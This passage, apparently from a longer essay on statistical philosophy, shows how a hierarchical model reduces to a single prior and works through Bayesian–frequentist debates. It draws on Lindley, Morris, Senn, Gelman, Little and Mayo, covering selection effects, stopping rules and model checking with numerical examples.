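A FAB interval keeps its coverage even if the prior is wrong. A subjective Bayesian, who treats probability as a measure of personal uncertainty, gives up that protection. In Morris's general model, such a Bayesian allows only one distribution at the top level and accepts whatever follows from it by Bayes' theorem.

### How a hierarchy becomes one prior

A model with several levels seems to keep more possibilities open than a single prior does, but the difference disappears once the top level has a distribution. If π(θ | A) is the distribution of θ for each value of A, and p(A) is the top-level prior, then the distribution of θ is

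π(θ) = ∫ π(θ | A) p(A) dA.

This expression contains no unknown hyperparameters. An analyst who starts with π(θ) gets the same posterior for θ as one who works through the levels.

Suppose Y ~ N(θ, 1) and θ ~ N(0, A), where A is either 0 or 4 with equal probability. If A is 0, θ is exactly 0. The combined prior on θ therefore puts half its probability on 0 and distributes the other half as N(0, 4).

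We can instead work through the levels. The measurement has variance 1 + A, so it follows N(0, 1) if A is 0 and N(0, 5) if A is 4. At y = 1, these densities are 0.242 and 0.161, so the posterior probability that A is 0 is 0.242/0.403, or 0.60. At y = 3, the densities are 0.0044 and 0.0725, and the probability falls to 0.06. The posterior mean of θ is 0 if A is 0 and 0.8y if A is 4. Averaging over A gives 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 at y = 1 and 0.94 × 2.4 = 2.26 at y = 3. The combined prior gives the same answers because the probability that A is 0 equals the probability that θ is exactly 0.

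With several units, the hierarchy reduces to one joint prior that links all the parameters. Suppose the unit with a measurement of 1 shares its A with a second unit. If the second measurement is 3, the probability that A is 0 drops from 0.60 to 0.08, and the first unit's estimate rises from 0.32 to 0.73. If the second measurement is 0, the probability rises to 0.77 and the estimate falls to 0.18. An analyst who commits to one prior can therefore still learn about A, but the prior fixes in advance how each possible set of data will change the answer.

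### The case for only one

In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, Lindley (2000) describes how he moved over 50 years from frequentist to subjective Bayesian. His argument starts by comparing your uncertainty about an event with drawing a ball at random from an urn of N balls, of which R are red. If the event seems to you exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball, its probability for you is R/N. Proportions of balls add and multiply in fixed ways. For example, if 30 balls in 100 are red and 20 are blue, the chance of a red or blue ball is 0.3 + 0.2. He argues that your uncertainties must combine in the same ways, which makes them probabilities.

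Lindley adds three other arguments for this conclusion. One uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose you would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Someone can sell you both for £1.10, and you will collect only £1 whether or not it rains. Bruno de Finetti showed that you avoid every such loss exactly when your prices obey the rules of probability.

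Another route, also from de Finetti, scores each stated number x by a penalty such as (x − E)², where E is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Stating 0.6 for both rain and no rain gives a total penalty of 0.52 whether or not it rains, while stating 0.5 for both gives 0.50. In the last route, Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 each made reasonable-looking assumptions about how to choose under uncertainty and deduced that the chooser must use probabilities.

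The argument applies to A as much as to θ. An analyst who allows both A = 0 and A = 4 without assigning them probabilities is uncertain about A but has not quantified that uncertainty. Assigning the probabilities turns the class of priors into a single prior.

Prior weights on A matter when the analyst has to act. Suppose an insurance policy costs £15 and pays £100 if θ is more than 1 away from zero. After a measurement of 1, the probability of a payout is 0 if A is 0 and about 0.43 if A is 4. An analyst without weights knows only that the policy is worth between £0 and £43. With equal prior weights on the two values of A, the probability is 0.17, so the policy is worth about £17 and the analyst should buy it. An analyst who guards against the worst case would reject the policy, which amounts to acting as if A were certainly 0.

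The weak point is the assumption that a person must be willing to buy or sell every bet at one price. Lindley himself recommends Peter Walley's 1991 critique of the axioms. Walley's theory lets people set a higher price for selling than for buying, and refuse to bet at prices in between. Someone who would pay nothing for the insurance policy, and would sell it only for £43 or more, is safe from a Dutch book. Avoiding guaranteed losses therefore doesn't require a single prior. The pressure to hold one comes from having to choose, but a worst-case rule will produce a choice without one.

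Coherence, the consistency that these arguments demand, also doesn't make a prior accurate. An analyst who is certain that every baseball player will bat .400 can still be coherent.

### Lindley's two complaints

Lindley disliked the middle of Morris's scale. Morris recalls him saying, "There is no one less Bayesian than an empirical Bayesian", and thought the remark was mainly about Robbins. Robbins's method uses the form of a posterior mean but puts no distribution on the unknown prior. Lindley thought probability should describe that uncertainty too.

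The remark also applies to plug-in methods, which treat estimated hyperparameters as known. It is a much weaker objection to a hierarchical model with a top-level prior. In a comment on a later paper by Efron, Gelman credits Lindley and Smith's 1972 work, among others, with incorporating empirical Bayes into hierarchical Bayes, which he considers part of a coherent theory.

Lindley's other complaint is about people who state a prior but treat it merely as a device for constructing a procedure, which they then test by frequentist standards. In a passage quoted in Deborah Mayo's blog post *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"*, he writes that the full Bayesian approach involves "a drastic change in the way that you think about statistical methods".

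Morris and his co-authors do what Lindley objects to. Morris's improper flat prior on A could not describe anyone's beliefs, and Hirose and Lahiri's multi-goal prior, which changes from area to area, is even further from Lindley's position.

Lindley's complaint shows that users of these priors can't justify their answers by coherence and have to rely on the frequentist tests, though it doesn't show that the answers are bad. Morris accepts this, and describes himself as one of many statisticians who do not adopt one perspective exclusively. In a comment on Harold Jeffreys, Lindley denies that statisticians can choose to be eclectic, because he holds that uncertainties must obey the rules of probability. Mayo, a philosopher who defends frequentist methods, agrees with Lindley that the difference can be drastic.

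### Where the prior comes from

Lindley assumes only that people would want to measure their uncertainty if they knew how, not that they can easily do so. He compares uncertainty to the distance to the moon, which exists even for someone who has no idea how to measure it. The comparison supports the theory more than it helps the analyst, who still has to write down a prior.

In *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) explains how demanding this commitment is. The prior must be the distribution you would use to bet now, and although later data will update it to a posterior, they must never make you want to change the prior itself. A prior that is too vague fails the first condition, and one that is too narrow may fail the second.

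A standard prior also contains more information than it seems to. Senn drew true means from a normal prior with variance 25 and compared their distribution with the prior. The fit was poor with 10 or 100 draws and only fair with 1,000. Someone who states a normal prior with a known mean and variance therefore claims to know as much as a person who has seen thousands of true values. Even if the variance is large enough to make the prior vague about any one mean, the prior is still a precise claim about the whole distribution.

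An analyst who is unsure about the prior can add another level, but that level needs a prior too. In the comments on Senn's post, Mayo asked where the priors on priors would stop, and a reader answered that they never need to. Suppose that θ is normal around a mean, that this mean is normal around another mean, and so on, with a known variance at each level. The variance of θ is then the sum of these variances. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the sum approaches 2. For a single measurement Y with variance 1 and a prior centred on 0, the posterior mean then approaches 2Y/3. If every level adds 1, the sum grows without limit, and the posterior approaches N(Y, 1), the same as from a flat prior.

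This answers the logical worry about an endless regress, at least for normal means. It doesn't help an analyst who is unsure about the variances, as Morris is about A. The data help more when a level contains many units. In *Rejoinder*, Gelman (2008) argues that frequency properties usually need no special attention at the intermediate levels of a model, where there are many groups, and that the concern is mainly with parameters at the top that have no replication. A is such a parameter in the baseball example, which has 18 players but only one A. Even there, replacing the flat prior on A with Berger and Strawderman's alternative made little difference to the estimates.

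A harder problem is that the single prior must include every possibility the analyst might ever want to consider. *G.A. Barnard's 101st Birthday* (2016) reproduces an exchange in which George Barnard raised this with Savage. Savage had suggested adding "something else" to the end of the list of hypotheses. Barnard asked how likely a penny is to come up heads if "something else" is true. Nobody knows that probability, and without it nobody can apply Bayes' theorem. Lindley called the objection a red herring.

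Statisticians can always calculate probabilities within the set of hypotheses they have listed, and for many decisions this is enough. But Gelman and Shalizi (2013) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that adding a "none of the above" entry is more than a small technical fix, because in general it can change the posterior substantially. They add that a Bayesian who only updates by Bayes' theorem can never come to believe anything the prior gave zero probability.

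### A treatment chosen because it looked best

Philip Dawid showed in 1994 that the form of the prior matters especially when the data determine which question to ask. Suppose a laboratory tests ten compounds and picks the one with the highest measured activity. A frequentist expects that measurement to be too high, because luck probably helped the compound come first, and adjusts for the selection. A Bayesian conditions on all the data, so the posterior for that compound is the same whether the laboratory chose it in advance or because it came first.

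Senn's *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (2008) works through an example in which each compound has true activity μᵢ ~ N(0, 1), independently of the others, and a measurement Xᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, σ²). The posterior mean of μᵢ is Xᵢ/(1 + σ²). If σ² is 1/2 and the highest measurement is 3, the estimated activity of that compound is 2, whether the laboratory tested one compound or 100.

The estimate does shrink the measurement, which corrects for luck. In a simulation with σ² = 4, Senn selected 500 compounds at random and another 500 that each had the highest measurement in a group of ten. The slope of the true values against the measurements was 0.19 for the first set and 0.20 for the second, close to the theoretical 0.2 for both. If the prior is right, no further adjustment is necessary, and the other nine compounds add no information because the prior already describes the whole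 population.

Senn then supposes that the compounds belong to one chemical class with an unknown mean φ:

φ ~ N(0, 1 − γ²), μᵢ | φ ~ N(φ, γ²).

For a single compound, this gives the same N(0, 1) prior whatever γ² is. With more compounds, the joint prior depends on γ², and the other compounds provide information about φ. The table shows the results of Senn's formula when σ² is 1/2, the best compound measures 3 and the others average 1.

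| Variance within the class, γ² | 1 compound | 2 compounds | 5 compounds | 100 compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If γ² is 0, all the compounds have the same true activity, and the estimate for the best one falls towards the average of the others. If γ² is 0.75, the estimate rises above 2, because the others averaged 1 when the prior mean was 0, which suggests that this is a good class. Given the measurements, the estimate still doesn't depend on the compound having come first, but it does depend on how the compound compares with the others.

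An analyst who has thought carefully about the activity of one compound therefore still has to complete the prior by choosing γ² before studying a second, because measurements of the first can't supply it. Senn adds that the class may itself resemble other classes, which would call for another level. Dawid, in a remark that Mayo posted under Senn's 2013 article, said that selecting the parameter after seeing the data can greatly increase sensitivity to the prior, and that an uncritical choice of prior can lead to "formal posterior inferences you simply should not believe".

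Senn also gives a case in which every Bayesian must adjust. Someone takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the highest group mean. All ten groups contain information about the same parameter, so a Bayesian who sees only that mean must apply Bayes' theorem using the distribution of the maximum of ten group means.

### Stopping a trial early

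In many clinical trials, researchers can check the results partway through and stop if the treatment appears to work. Testing at the 5% level both halfway through and at the end would reject a true null hypothesis about 8% of the time. Frequentists therefore adjust the tests, while Bayesians usually leave the posterior unchanged. Little notes in *Calibrated Bayes* (2006) that each side cites this example against the other, and he asks what a clinician should make of it.

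*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, by Simon Kristensen and Erik Parner, examines this problem for estimates. Two investigators take measurements with a standard deviation of 2. Investigator A always takes ten. Investigator B also plans to take ten, but stops after five if the mean of those five is above 1. In a simulated example with a true effect of 2, the first five measurements averaged 0.77, so B continued and ended up with the same data as A, ten measurements averaging 0.88.

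Suppose first that the true effect is fixed at 2 and only the data vary. B's trial continues to ten measurements about 13% of the time, and only when it has started badly. The final mean in those trials averages about 1.28, far below 2. A frequentist in B's position may correct for this bias, which raises the estimate from 0.88 to 1.2.

Suppose each trial has its own true effect, drawn from the prior N(1, 4). Among trials that continue and finish with a mean of 1.28, the average true effect is about 1.25. Shrinkage towards the prior mean explains the small difference, and the decision to continue has no influence on it. With the observed mean of 0.88, both investigators have a posterior mean of 0.89.

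Both calculations are correct. The first concerns the estimates that one true effect can produce, and the second concerns the true effects that could have produced one estimate. Gelman illustrates the difference with the heights of mothers and daughters. Suppose both groups average 160 cm, with equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5. For a mother of 170 cm, the Bayesian prediction of her daughter's height is 165 cm. The estimate that is unbiased for each fixed daughter's height is 180 cm, which would be a poor prediction.

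Kristensen and Parner also question whether the posterior must ignore the stopping rule. They treat the stopping threshold as a parameter that may depend on the true effect. In their example, investigators tend to set it about 0.5 below the true effect, give or take 0.1. B's decision to continue suggests that the threshold was above 0.77 and the effect is probably above about 1.27. B's posterior mean rises to 1.62, while A's stays at 0.89 because A would have continued anyway. If the threshold and the effect are independent in the prior, the two posteriors agree.

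This shows that the usual Bayesian result depends on a prior assumption, but the calculation ignores the threshold, which B knows. If B conditions on the actual threshold of 1, the same prior gives a posterior mean of about 1.48. An investigator who knew the threshold but never intended to stop would get the same answer, because the interim look adds no information once the threshold is known. The change from 0.89 comes entirely from treating the threshold as evidence about the effect. A real analyst would need good reason to believe that trial designers can place thresholds so accurately.

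### One prior, open to rejection

Little proposes that statisticians use Bayesian methods for inference within a model and frequentist methods for developing and checking the model. He calls this calibrated Bayes and credits it mainly to George Box and Donald Rubin. In 1984 Rubin advised applied statisticians to be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice".

In Little's example, seven measurements have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% interval for the true mean, with the standard deviation estimated from the data, is 1 ± 0.92. Suppose the experimenter remembers that the true standard deviation is at least 1.5. Even if it were exactly 1.5, the standard interval for a known standard deviation would be 1 ± 1.11, so the original interval looks too narrow. But the original method still has exactly 95% coverage across repeated samples, and Little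 knows of no other interval that has exact coverage and uses the new information properly. The Bayesian interval, from a standard vague prior restricted to standard deviations of at least 1.5, is 1 ± 1.45.

The analyst then checks the model. In Little's check, about 6.5% of samples simulated from the fitted model had a variance as low as the observed one, which is unusual but not enough to reject the model. This check averages over the posterior. Box's earlier version averages over the prior, as in the comparison of m(y) with the data, and can reject a vague prior that would have had little effect on the answer.

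When a stopping rule allows an interim look at the data, calibrated Bayes requires no adjustment for it. But Little adds that such looks make the inference more sensitive to the prior, so the model needs more careful checking. He also leaves some questions open, including how much an analyst can look at the data while developing a model without corrupting the inference.

Gelman and Shalizi go further and treat the prior as a testable assumption. They argue that a prior can't represent the analyst's beliefs in most applied work, because most statisticians don't believe their models. They see it more as a way to stabilize estimates.

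Their case for checking rests on what happens when the prior excludes the truth. Suppose the prior allows only A = 0 or A = 4, but A is really 25. The measurements of 20 units would then have a variance of about 26. Bayes' theorem would make the analyst practically certain that A is 4, because 0 fits even worse. But if the analyst simulates 20 new units with A = 4, the variance of their measurements will be around 5, and will exceed 12 less than once in 1,000 tries. The check reveals the problem, which the posterior probabilities miss because they only compare the two values the prior allows.

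In an analysis of US elections, Gelman and his colleagues began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that it didn't fit, so they let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

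An analyst who follows this approach uses one prior at a time but is willing to replace it in response to the data, which breaks Senn's second condition for a fully Bayesian analysis. On Morris's scale, the inference is at the Bayesian end, but the analyst is not committed to staying there.

### The prior as a record of other problems

Gelman also interprets the prior without appealing to personal belief. In a blog post about a paper by the statistician Christian Hennig, he defines the true prior as the distribution of parameter values over all the problems to which people will fit the model. Any prior used in practice then approximates the true one, and Bayesian inference is a kind of frequentist inference. The Y/2 ± 1.386 interval had 95% coverage when averaged over the prior, and under this definition that average is over real uses of the model.

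It is hard to decide which problems to include. One reader of the post gave the example of testing drinking water for lead. A prior based on 10,000 water suppliers might run from 0 to 25 parts per billion with a mean of 1, but the chemist may be testing a town with old lead pipes, or one built in the last decade without any. Gelman agreed that it would not make sense to choose a prior for a particular problem by considering every use of the method. He uses the idea to evaluate procedures, and considers himself a frequentist when studying a method's properties and a Bayesian when analysing data.

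Hennig rejects the idea that a true prior exists. He regards both the prior and the sampling model as idealizations that people imagine to help them reason, and judges them by how well they work. His objection weakens Gelman's justification but does not affect the practical advice, since a statistician can simulate many plausible problems without believing that one distribution truly describes them.

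Mayo has a deeper objection. If a hypothesis is drawn at random from an urn in which a known share are true, that share is the probability of drawing a true hypothesis, but Mayo denies that it measures the evidence for the particular hypothesis drawn. Her objection is strong for a scientific theory, which has no obvious urn, but weaker for a hospital, because a regulator assesses thousands of hospitals and will act on the results for all of them.

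### Frequentist objections and replies

Some statisticians defend Bayesian methods because they often give the same numbers as frequentist ones or perform better in frequentist tests. Mayo replies that we need to know what is responsible for the success. She and David Cox argue that if Bayesian machinery produces good frequentist solutions, this shows only that it is technically useful for goals other than its own. Hennig answered that it is often hard to tell which philosophy is responsible, and that the cause may be something both share. In Christiansen and Morris's hospital simulations, the success probably comes from averaging over the unknown variance. A frequentist can adopt that step for its coverage without accepting anything Lindley says about belief.

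Mayo also repeats a question that Fisher asked in 1934. If priors let personal beliefs affect the result, why would we want them? And if we design them to have almost no effect, why do we need them? Gelman's reply to a similar challenge is that it assumes one data set and a choice of priors, while a hierarchical model applies one prior to many data sets. He gives the example of cancer rates in about 3,000 US counties. If a county has y cases among n people, and the prior is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the estimate is

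(α + y)/(β + n).

With the same prior, this estimate is almost the raw rate y/n in a large county and close to the prior mean, α/β, in a small one. The counties themselves also provide evidence about α and β. The reply is convincing for counties, but it doesn't cover a top-level prior for a quantity that has no counterparts.

Larry Wasserman, a statistician who favours frequentist guarantees, wrote in a comment on Mayo's post *Comments on Wasserman's "what is Bayesian/frequentist inference?"* that he first looks for procedures with correct coverage and only then tries to make the intervals short. Elsewhere he described Bayesian inference as the analysis of subjective beliefs, without frequency guarantees. Gelman objected in *Against overly restrictive definitions* that his own priors are no more subjective than the logistic regressions and normal distributions in frequentist textbooks. Wasserman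 replied that by "subjective" he had only meant probabilities that are not long-run frequencies.

Gelman also questions how useful the guarantees are. Wasserman had predicted that particle physicists' confidence intervals would prove to have their stated coverage once later experiments measured the quantities precisely. Gelman cites reviews from 1962 and 1986 showing that past intervals for physical constants generally had less than their stated coverage, because the models left out systematic errors. He expects Bayesian intervals would have had the same problem.

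Mayo also objects to Wasserman's summary. She regards a low long-run error rate as necessary but not sufficient, and as a by-product of the more important goal of finding out whether a method could have revealed a mistake in the case at hand. If a procedure had little chance of finding a flaw in a claim, its failure to find one is poor evidence for the claim.

A reader of her post gave the example of a bag with 20 black balls and one white ball, and someone who always bets that the next ball will be black. The bets are wrong only once in 21 draws on average, but they are wrong every time the ball is white. The rule is useless as a test of the ball's colour because it gives the same answer whatever the colour. Lindley would not object to the bet, since black has a probability of 20/21 and a person who has to choose before seeing the ball can't do better.
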